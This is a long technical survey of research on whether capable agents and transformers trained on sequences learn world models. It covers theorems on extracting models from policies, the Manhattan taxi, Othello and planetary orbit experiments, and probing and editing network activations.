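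The example with n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, shows how loose the bound is. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within 1 of 50P, so its error is at most 0.02, compared with the guaranteed 0.07. When P = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.5 has to switch between 23 and 27 successes, so its error is at most 0.04, compared with the guaranteed 0.10.

For a rare transition with a probability of 0.01, however, the error limit at n = 101 and δ = 0 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore treat the transition as impossible and still satisfy the guarantee. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with imperfect performance or limited horizons may only need to learn the more common transitions. Such agents may not learn rare but harmful ones, such as a robot vacuum cleaner falling down the stairs.

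### The experiment with 20 states

To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simpler version of the extraction method with weaker guarantees.

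At a depth setting of 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained for 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained for 10,000. Raising the depth setting, which makes the goals longer, helped well-trained agents most. Going from 10 to 600 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.031 for the agents trained for 10,000 steps, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those trained for 500, probably because more precise questions can't make up for what an agent never learned.

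Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The extraction still worked well when average regret was low. All the agents planned with an explicit world model, but the extraction method had access only to their policies. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model acquires an implicit one.

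### One-step goals

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other extraction method could provide one. To reach a given set of states on the next step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to get there, not how likely that action is to succeed.

The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effect. Every action is then optimal for every one-step goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. Suppose a vacuum cleaner has two buttons and each gets it over a sill with the same probability. Always pressing the left button is optimal whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so the policy contains no information about the probability.

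In a fixed environment, an agent needs a world model only if its tasks take several steps. The agent in Richens and Everitt's theorems makes only one decision but still needs a causal model, because it has to decide correctly under many different distribution shifts.

### Why new environments require more than new goals

Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a hospital robot can call the cleaners. After a call, it finds one of four combinations: a sign and a wet floor, a sign and a dry floor, a wet floor without a sign, or neither. If it knows the probability of each combination, given its action and the current state, it can plan for any goal involving signs and floors. It doesn't need to know whether wet floors lead to signs or the reverse.

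If somebody removes all the signs, the robot does need to know whether the cleaners mop where they see a sign, because removing the signs affects the floors only if they do. Both possibilities can fit the same transition probabilities, so even perfect competence at every goal in the old environment doesn't determine how the robot should act in the new one.

Transition probabilities contain some causal information, because they give the effects of the agent's own actions. The causal model determines these probabilities, but they generally don't determine how variables influence each other within a single time step. By Richens and Everitt's third theorem, the causal model is also enough to find the best policy for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. An agent that copes with every shift for one goal therefore has the information it needs for these other goals too.

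Neither set of theorems covers an agent whose actions affect its environment when the transition probabilities also change, such as a robot that has to plan a route after one of its wheels has worn down. The proof about shifts excludes decisions that affect the environment, which rules out most robots and software agents. Richens and Everitt expect their first two theorems to extend to such decisions, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they don't prove it. The theorem about goals allows actions to change the environment but assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same.

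### Average performance and hidden states

Real agents rarely meet a standard that applies to every goal. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces such a standard with a limit on average regret over a specified set of either-or bets. Nayebi also allows the agent to choose at random between its options, as many trained policies do.

The argument relies on how much regret a wrong bet causes. If one bet succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, always choosing the worse one gives a proportional regret of 2/3. An agent with a regret of 0.02 on this choice can therefore pick the worse bet at most 3% of the time, so its choices reliably indicate which outcome is more likely. Its choices are less informative when the two bets have similar chances of success, because picking the worse one then causes almost no regret.

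Nayebi adds up these choices to estimate the transition probabilities and proves a bound on the average error. Part of this bound shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but another part depends on average regret and does not shrink. Under the weaker assumption, longer goals can't make up for poor performance, as they could under the worst-case standard for any failure rate below 100%. The result helps explain why extraction worked in the experiment with 20 states, where average regret was low although every agent failed completely at some goals.

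Nayebi proves that recovering the effects of actions, even with perfect transition probabilities, doesn't in general determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose each of two buttons works half the time. In one machine, a hidden coin makes both buttons work or both fail. In another, the coin determines which one works. An agent that presses one button at a time finds the same probabilities in both machines. But if it presses the left button and it fails, pressing the right one instead would certainly have failed in the first machine and worked in the second.

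The theorems above about goals and transition probabilities also assume that the agent sees the whole state. If part of the state is hidden, the chance of winning a bet becomes an average over all the states that fit the agent's observations. Environments with different hidden workings can then produce the same behaviour on every goal up to a given depth, so low regret no longer determines the true transition probabilities.

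Nayebi therefore asks what the agent must remember. Suppose a vacuum cleaner enters one of two corridors that look identical and must bet on whether it will meet a step if it drives forward. The probability is 0.9 in one corridor and 0.1 in the other. If its memory is the same whichever way it came, it must use the same betting policy in both. When both corridors are equally common, its average regret is 44% under any such policy. To do better, it needs some memory of its route.

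Nayebi's theorems for partly observed environments generalise this idea. They show that an agent with low average regret on suitable bets must have a memory that separates histories with clearly different futures. This predictive memory only has to capture distinctions that the tasks test, so it need not be a complete map of the hidden state. For example, the theorems don't require the vacuum cleaner to remember which corridor it entered if no bet depends on that.

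Nayebi lists Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) among the papers that extend the recovery of world models from behaviour by recovering a model explicitly when the agent observes the whole state. Their work would therefore be closer to the example of the vacuum cleaner at the sill than to the one in the identical corridors, which can't observe the whole state.

### What a pass or a failure proves

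The theorem about shifts implies that an agent without an approximate causal model must exceed the regret limit under at least one shift in the set, but it doesn't identify which one. The hospital robot that follows warning signs could pass tests with new floor plans, new lighting and a new moisture sensor, and fail only when somebody changes how the signs relate to the floors.

The theorem shows that agents with low regret under every shift have the model. It doesn't cover agents that fail under some shift, so a single failure doesn't prove that the model is absent. An agent may have the right model and still plan badly, just as a chess program with perfect rules can lose because it doesn't search far enough ahead. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may then underestimate what the agent has learned. An agent may also have the right model but not know that anything has changed.

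By the converse theorem, an agent will have low regret if it has an accurate causal model, knows which shift has occurred, and calculates its decision correctly. If an agent does not have low regret, at least one of these conditions is false, and finding out which requires further evidence.

Passing a finite number of tests doesn't prove that the full model is present either. Suppose the agent that guesses about mopping is correct in tests at p = 1, 0.75 and 0.5. It must switch its guess somewhere between p = 0.5 and p = 0.75, so the probability of mopping could be anything from 0.67 to 1. A table with three rows would pass the same tests but have no answer at p = 0.6. Testing at p = 0.62 and p = 0.63 as well would narrow the range to 0.79 to 0.81, but a table with two more rows would also pass those tests.

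The theorem about goals is less demanding, because competence at a finite set of goals is enough to determine an approximate model of a fixed environment. But the set is large. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and measuring each one with 50 attempts requires competence at about 100,000 either-or goals. To establish that the agent's failure rate is within the limit, the tester also has to compare its success rate, which repeated trials can only estimate, with the best achievable one.

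Each test an agent passes still rules out some incorrect models, and a well-chosen test rules out many. But to infer from a few passes that the agent will behave well under an untested shift, we need an additional assumption about how it generalises, which the theorems don't provide.

### Information in a policy and its use in planning

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other purpose. In the mopping example, the experimenter varies p, records the agent's guesses and solves the equation, while the agent only has to switch its guess at p = 0.625. It could do so by calculating the chance that the corridor was mopped, or by applying a fixed threshold that training happened to set at the correct value.

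A table that listed the correct decision for every possible shift would therefore count as containing the causal model, even though it never predicts anything. This is a weaker sense of "having a model" than Craik's, in which an organism uses its model to try out actions before taking them. Since a network's internal activity determines its actions, any information in the policy must be present in the network, but the theorem doesn't establish where it is or whether a simple probe could read it.

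The extracted model can also be wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, with the same limits on the error. If a vacuum cleaner wrongly treats the sill as nearly impassable, its bets will reveal that mistake. Extraction could therefore be useful for checking an agent before deployment, although a realistic environment would require far more queries than one with 20 states.

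The theorems apply equally to agents with and without an explicit world model. Richens and colleagues nevertheless see their result as a reason to build explicit models, because a general agent has to learn how its environment works either way. This removes one argument against explicit models, but it doesn't show that a separate component learns the same information more efficiently or uses it better after a distribution shift.

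## Sequence models tested with detours and new tasks

Proofs about capable agents don't show whether ordinary training produces such agents. To find out, researchers can train a network from random initial weights on data from a small world whose rules they know completely. They can calculate the right answer in any situation, including situations that never occurred in training. The network has seen only this data, so it can't have picked up the answer elsewhere, as a language model might have from a textbook. The researchers also make any later change themselves, so they know exactly what changed.

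Most of these experiments train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token in a sequence, such as the next move in a game. The model becomes a simple agent when someone follows its predictions. For example, a network that predicts a taxi's next turn, given the destination, is a policy for driving there, and any map it has learned is an implicit world model.

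### Why legal moves are an easy test

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies deterministic finite automata, which are worlds with finitely many states. In any given state, each token is either illegal or leads to exactly one next state. Board games and street maps are both examples. A model has recovered the world if, after any legal sequence of tokens, it can generate every legal continuation and no illegal ones.

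Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the world if and only if it allows exactly the legal next tokens in every state. This result does not justify the usual test, which counts how often the model's top prediction is legal, because a model that is almost perfect on that test may still be far from recovering the world.

Their example is cumulative Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if the column is already full. If the board has 1,000 rows, each column holds between 0 and 1,000 disks, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of all positions. A "model" that always picks a column at random therefore makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

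Telling two positions apart can take several moves. Suppose a column has room for three more disks in one position and five in another. The next three disks in that column are legal in both positions, but a fourth is legal only in the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about finite automata, guarantees that some sequence of tokens will distinguish any two states that differ. Vafa and colleagues use these distinguishing sequences to build two stricter tests.

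### Compression and distinction

Suppose one taxi drives two blocks east and then one north, while another leaves the same corner and drives one block north and then two east. Both end up at the same intersection, and if they also have the same destination, the same continuations are legal for both. The compression test uses pairs of histories like these and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after each.

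The distinction test compares histories that lead to different states. If only one of two intersections has a street going west, the model should allow "west" only there. Distinction recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces. Distinction precision is the share of the differences in the model's output that are real. The random Connect-4 player passes every compression test because it allows every move after every history, but its distinction recall is 0.

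A model "allows" a continuation if it gives each token a probability above 1%. For the compression test on maps, the researchers sample 30 complete continuations after one history and check them against the other history. A single mismatch gives the pair a score of 0; otherwise it scores 1. Compression precision is the average of these scores.

This is a strict test. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of a mismatch, about half of the pairs would fail. A low score therefore shows that the model doesn't treat the two histories as equivalent, but most of its continuations could still be correct.

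### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. They took pickup and dropoff points from real taxi records and generated the routes themselves. One training set contained the shortest routes, another contained "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks through the streets. Each sequence gave the origin, the destination and then a list of directions.

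On new pairs of origins and destinations, between 96% and 99% of the routes that the models generated were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the actual shortest route 97% of the time. All three models almost always predicted a legal next turn, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their internal activity in at least 91% of cases. The stricter tests gave very different results:

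| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model's compression precision fell from 100% to 50% when the test compared complete continuations instead of only the next turn.

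Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each step, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one with a fixed probability, while making sure that the destination was still reachable. The table shows the share of valid routes at each detour rate:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
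| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The detours didn't change the map, so an agent with a correct map could have planned a new route from wherever it ended up. The shortest routes in the training data average about 41 tokens, so at a detour rate of 1%, roughly a third of trips should include at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually made the route invalid.

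### Why random walks helped

The random-walk model had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 89 million for the shortest-route model, and about 39 times as many training tokens. But model size and the amount of data can't explain the whole difference. The model trained on noisy shortest routes was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as many training tokens as the shortest-route model, yet it handled random detours no better than the shortest-route model. Random walks also provide variety, because they include turns that a sensible driver wouldn't take.

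Training on random walks also makes the detour test easier, because a route full of random legal turns closely resembles the random-walk model's training data but is unfamiliar to the other two models. The random-walk model's success therefore partly reflects a wider training distribution. It doesn't show that the model could handle something absent from its training data, such as a closed street, which would change the map.

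Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes, using 6,400 trips between randomly chosen intersections. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route couldn't continue otherwise. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. Random mistakes in following a correct map therefore don't explain the model's errors.

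The origins and destinations of these trips were also distributed differently from those in the training data. Only 65–80% of the models' routes were valid, compared with more than 95% on familiar kinds of trips. Some of this drop may have come from sampling each turn at random instead of always choosing the most likely one.

### Othello and seating puzzles

The training data mattered just as much in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The championship model had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When they replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship model's games remained valid, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's.

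This is good evidence that ordinary next-token training can produce a model that follows the rules of its world almost perfectly. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games include only a narrow selection of the positions the rules allow.

The researchers also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats, where different statements can leave the same possibilities. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was only 0.21. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B, although the paper's text wrongly puts the maximum at 40%. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

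### Learning a new task from a few examples

Another way to test a model is to give it a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies foundation models, which are trained on one large dataset and then adapted to other uses. The paper defines a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. A world model in this sense is closer to a representation of the current state than to a next-state predictor.

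A few examples never determine how a learner should treat every other case. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill in the missing cases in one way rather than another. For example, a physicist who saw a few measurements of a planet would probably try to explain them using masses and distances. In the same way, a model that has learned the states of its world should use them when it learns something new.

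The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read a network's internal activity as an ordinary probe does. For a world with finitely many states, it works as follows:

1. Give each state a random label, either 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the model further on 100 inputs, using the labels of their states.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with new random labels, for a total of 100 copies.

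A state that doesn't appear among the examples has no correct label. But if the model generalises by state, it should always give two inputs in the same state the same label, and should often give inputs in different states different labels.

The simplest test used a walker on a line of five positions. From the left end, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second position. If a copy of the model gives these two sequences different labels, it is using something other than the position.

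Every model always predicted legal moves on this line. But on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored only 0.48 for giving the same state consistent labels and 0.68 for separating different states. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a fixed-size memory at every step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The models generally scored worse on longer lines.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

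Vafa and colleagues used the same approach to test whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits learns Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million sequences, each for a different solar system with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its R², the share of the variation its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999 on data it had not seen.

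Predicting an orbit doesn't require Newton's laws. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers therefore trained the transformer further to predict the forces on the planets in our solar system, giving it 1% of the correct values, but its predictions were poor. In the inductive bias probe, the model also often made similar predictions for very different physical states and different predictions for similar ones.

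In a larger experiment, the researchers used 10,000 solar systems and then searched for a formula that matched the predicted strength of the force. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and three didn't include distance. A simple method with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

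This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the positions alone don't determine that mass. However, Vafa and colleagues also supplied two force values from each test orbit, enough to work out the missing factor if the model had used the correct law. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another incorrect formula. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces separately for each planet, so the planet's mass didn't matter.

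The five formulas may not be rules that the model uses, because a formula search can return a result even when the predictions have no simple pattern. They are better evidence that the model lacked a consistent force law than that it had learned five different ones. The experiment tested whether the model could reuse what it had learned. It never pushed a planet off course or changed the strength of gravity, so it did not directly show how the model would respond to an intervention.

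The researchers also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the planet's positions and ten force values for each of five solar systems, without being told that the values were forces. Most predictions were poor, but with so few systems and no mention of forces, the test is weak evidence about what the models knew about gravity.

### Grouping Othello boards by their legal moves

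Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on Othello games, and each one's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. On the inductive bias probe, the transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same board consistent labels and 0.62 for separating different boards. A transformer trained only on the labels, from random weights, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello games had therefore not made the transformer more likely to generalise by board.

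The networks partly grouped boards by their legal moves. The transformer's separation score was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. A model trained to reconstruct the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

A possible explanation is that next-token training directly rewards only distinctions that affect the next move. This is similar to Nayebi's result that an agent's memory has to capture only the distinctions its tasks test. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later, but a transformer can compute the missing details from the full list of moves when it needs them.

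Pre-training still helped with other tasks based on the board. For example, the pre-trained transformer was 96% accurate at predicting which colour had more pieces, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. The pre-trained model had therefore learned something useful about the board, even though it didn't consistently use the board to generalise from 100 random labels.

This also helps reconcile the results with the synthetic Othello model's earlier success. The compression, distinction and detour tests all used the original task of predicting legal moves. A model can follow the board closely in that task and still rely on something else when it learns a new one. Experiments that read and alter a network's internal activity provide separate evidence about whether it represents the board.

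### Coordinates and context length

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model failed because of how it received and processed the data. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens started with random representations, so the model had to learn from the data that bins 3,000 and 3,001 were next to each other.

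Liu and colleagues found that the original model had learned only a rough representation of position. The best linear readout of the coordinates from the token representations had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit turned into four blurred clusters. Without an accurate representation of position, a model would struggle to calculate gravitational force, which depends on distance.

In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of this map depended on the number of training tokens, D, and the number of bins, V:

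1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. The formula comes from small networks, and the gains from extra data slowed considerably when the researchers used 7,000 bins. Using fewer bins helped much more, but it makes the predictions less precise.

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this approach and found it worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to small errors that build up when a model uses its own predictions as inputs. They added noise to the inputs during training so that the model learned to tolerate such errors. On a simplified set of orbits, numerical coordinates then worked better than bins for every amount of data they tested.

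The last change was to limit how many past positions the model could see. With a long history, the transformer learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. With a short history, its internal representations contained Newtonian forces. The following approximation shows why, where r is now the planet's position, a is its acceleration and Δt is a short interval:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

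The last two positions show where the planet would go if it kept moving in a straight line. To correct this for gravity, the model needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It can't instead fit an ellipse to the earlier path, because two positions are too few.

The difference would matter under an intervention. If a passing object knocked a planet into a new orbit, a model that fitted an ellipse to the whole history would mix positions from before and after the collision, while one that calculated acceleration from the latest positions would soon be correct again.

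These results show that a transformer can learn a more causal model of orbits, but the researchers used their knowledge of physics to choose the right restriction. Two positions are enough only if the star's mass is fixed or known. In the original experiment, the mass varied between solar systems, so the model would have needed a longer history to infer the mass. In a less familiar environment, designers may not know how much history a model needs.

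### Changing the training objective

Other researchers have tried to improve the taxi models by changing what they learn to predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a transformer can look up any earlier token, so training does little to make it summarise the past consistently. As a result, it can have very different internal representations of two histories that lead to the same intersection.

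The NextLat method adds a small network to a transformer during training. The transformer's hidden state is the internal activity from which it calculates the probabilities of the next token. The small network learns to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token, and the transformer learns to make this prediction easier.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both networks predict perfectly, the hidden state contains everything in the history relevant to the future. The transformer's output layer gives the next token's probabilities, and the small network gives the hidden state that would follow each token. Repeating these two steps gives the probability of any future sequence. The small network is therefore a next-state predictor that takes tokens in place of actions. The small network isn't needed after training, so the transformer in the taxi tests had only an implicit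 model.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, study models that learn to predict several future tokens at once. They show that this makes the representations of histories with a shared future more similar, but can also create false shortcuts. Suppose the only routes in the training data are A → C → E and B → D → E. Since C and D both lead to E, learning to predict two steps ahead can strengthen the link from A to D, even though no street connects them.

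To reduce this problem, their method, LSE, also trains the model's representation of a future step to match the hidden state it reaches by following the real route. In small random graphs, predicting four tokens ahead raised the average probability of the illegal shortcuts they tested from 0.003% to 0.010%. Adding LSE reduced it to 0.006%.

The two groups used different taxi data, so the detour rates in this table differ as well:

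| Source | Training routes | Training objective | Compression precision | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Shortest | Next token | 0.10 | 69% at a 1% rate |
| Zhong and colleagues | Shortest | Next token | 0.11 | 69% at a 1% rate |
| Zhong and colleagues | Shortest | Eight tokens with LSE | 0.14 | 73% at a 1% rate |
| Vafa and colleagues | Random walks | Next token | 0.50 | 74% at a 75% rate |
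| Teoh and colleagues | Random walks | Next token | 0.65 | 85% at a 75% rate |
| Teoh and colleagues | Random walks | Eight tokens | 0.64 | 95% at a 75% rate |
| Teoh and colleagues | Random walks | NextLat | 0.71 | 95% at a 75% rate |

Teoh and colleagues used narrower networks and trained them on the data six times instead of once, because performance was still improving after the first pass. Even with the original objective, their model did better than the 2024 model, so some of the earlier model's weakness probably came from stopping training too early.

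Zhong and colleagues trained the shortest-route model for longer, going through the data 30 times, but their next-token version scored almost the same as the original. LSE improved the detour score by about 4 percentage points, only about twice the standard error of the difference, and reduced distinction precision from 0.36 to 0.29. For this task, changing the training routes made far more difference than changing the objective.

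The results also weaken the case for using compression precision to predict how well a model handles detours. Vafa and colleagues had found that the model with the best scores on their metrics was the most robust. But in the later experiments, predicting eight tokens raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95% without improving compression. Another method, which predicts several tokens jointly, halved compression precision to 0.32, yet 87% of its routes were still valid.

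Teoh and colleagues also tested NextLat's next-state predictor, a small network trained alongside the transformer, by itself. The task was to follow a series of instructions for rearranging five objects and keep track of their order. Training used series of 12 instructions. On series of 36, the two-layer transformer failed, but the small network was more than 95% accurate when given only the first hidden state from the transformer. This advantage may come from updating the state one step at a time, since a two-layer transformer probably can't solve the longer problem however it is trained.

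The benefits were much smaller in ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on educational web text. NextLat averaged 59.2% accuracy on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.8% for next-token training.

### A correct map with incorrect routes

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) questions whether the original random-walk model lacked a good map. It analyzed the network's internal workings and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan, although the map reconstructed from the model's routes was badly tangled.

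These findings are compatible because a taxi driver has to know the map, keep track of the taxi's position, and use both to choose a turn. A model with a correct map could still lose its place after some sequences of turns and then produce impossible routes. Vafa and colleagues' tests measured the combined result of these abilities, so they can't show which one failed.

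## What the inside of a network shows

Looking inside a network could help researchers tell whether an agent has a poor world model or uses a good one badly. It could also help when an agent's behaviour in familiar conditions fits more than one causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives an example in which two such models imply different decisions after an intervention. Researchers first have to work out what the network's internal activity encodes.

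### Reading a state and then changing it

The usual method has four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs for which the true state is known, such as the position on a game board, and record the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes on to the next.
2. Train a probe to predict the state from the activations, and test it on new inputs.
3. Change the activations partway through a computation so that the probe reads a different state, then let the network finish.
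4. Check whether the output is right for the new state.

A linear probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. It multiplies these weights by the activations g, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. To push the reading towards answer k, researchers can add a multiple α of w_k to the activations:

w_k · (g + αw_k) = w_k · g + α|w_k|²

The network's output changes correctly only if later layers use the same information as the probe, so a correct change is evidence that they do. A change in the probe's reading doesn't count as evidence, because the score for k always rises.

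Being able to read information from a network with a probe is weak evidence of a world model, because much of the information in a network doesn't affect what the agent does. A probe might read the colour of the wallpaper from a vacuum cleaner's network even if the colour never affects the steering. A flexible probe can also compute some of the information itself. Richens and colleagues point out that it may then be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe, or the two combined.

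Edits also need controls, because almost any large disturbance will change the output somehow. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to work better than no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. The edit should also leave unrelated information intact.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

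In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It received no rules and no picture of the board, only 60 tokens for the 60 squares where players can move. One version learned from 20 million "synthetic" games of random legal moves, and another learned from championship games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version and 5.17% for the championship version. Memorisation can't explain the synthetic version's low error rate, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the training data.

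They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate across all layers. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe was equally flexible for all three networks, so the gap between 25.4% and 1.7% must come from what training added to the activations.

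In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probes had done so badly. The synthetic model encodes each occupied square as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no fixed set of weights can pick out black. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was 99.6% accurate.

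Both groups tested whether the network uses this board by changing one square in the activations and comparing the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, they took the top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
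|---|---|---|
| One square, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One square, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes colour, by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc disappears, by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The first two rows are from Li and colleagues, who adjusted the activations in repeated small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board. The last two are from Nanda and colleagues, who needed only the addition shown above. The unreachable boards are the most informative because no legal game leads to them, so the training data can't have contained their legal moves.

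Li and colleagues had to repeat each edit in several layers for it to last. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour, probably because it still had access to the real list of moves.

Nanda and colleagues also found a representation of which discs each move had just flipped. This is closer to a next-state predictor than a representation of the board alone, because it describes how the move changed the state. Removing "flipped" from one square reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so this information also affects the predictions.

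In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that matches the models' representations to the board without labelled examples.

### A board computed by local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong by jylin04 and colleagues, examines a model trained on random legal Othello moves. Their best guess is that the network works out the board by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of it, rather than by replaying the game and flipping discs after each move, as a person would.

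One of these rules applies when someone has just played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank. It moves the reading for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but the rule also applies by mistake when B4 or C4 is "mine". Other rules then have to outweigh it, so the correct reading appears only in a later layer. The probe's readings for individual squares often rise and fall from layer to layer, as expected if the network were adding up many unreliable clues.

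The network seems to work out the legal moves from the board in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The researchers found 610 neurons that each respond almost exclusively to a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Three layers of such neurons covered 75% of the patterns. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, which suggests that several neurons contribute to each prediction. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corner moves are impossible at the start of the game.

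Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of such shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the right set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, so the network may not need every disc. But editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

The two findings are compatible. The edits show that the network stores a board and uses it to choose moves, while the local rules describe how it calculates the board and the moves. An ordinary computer program for finding legal moves also performs many local checks. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that if a machine ran all these checks at the same time, they could easily look like unrelated rules.

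The transformer's structure also prevents Othello-GPT from replaying a game move by move. A replay can take up to 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers. It can't start from the board it computed for the previous move either, because that board is ready only in a late layer, and the early layers that process the next move can't access it. A collection of local rules may therefore be close to the best solution the architecture allows.

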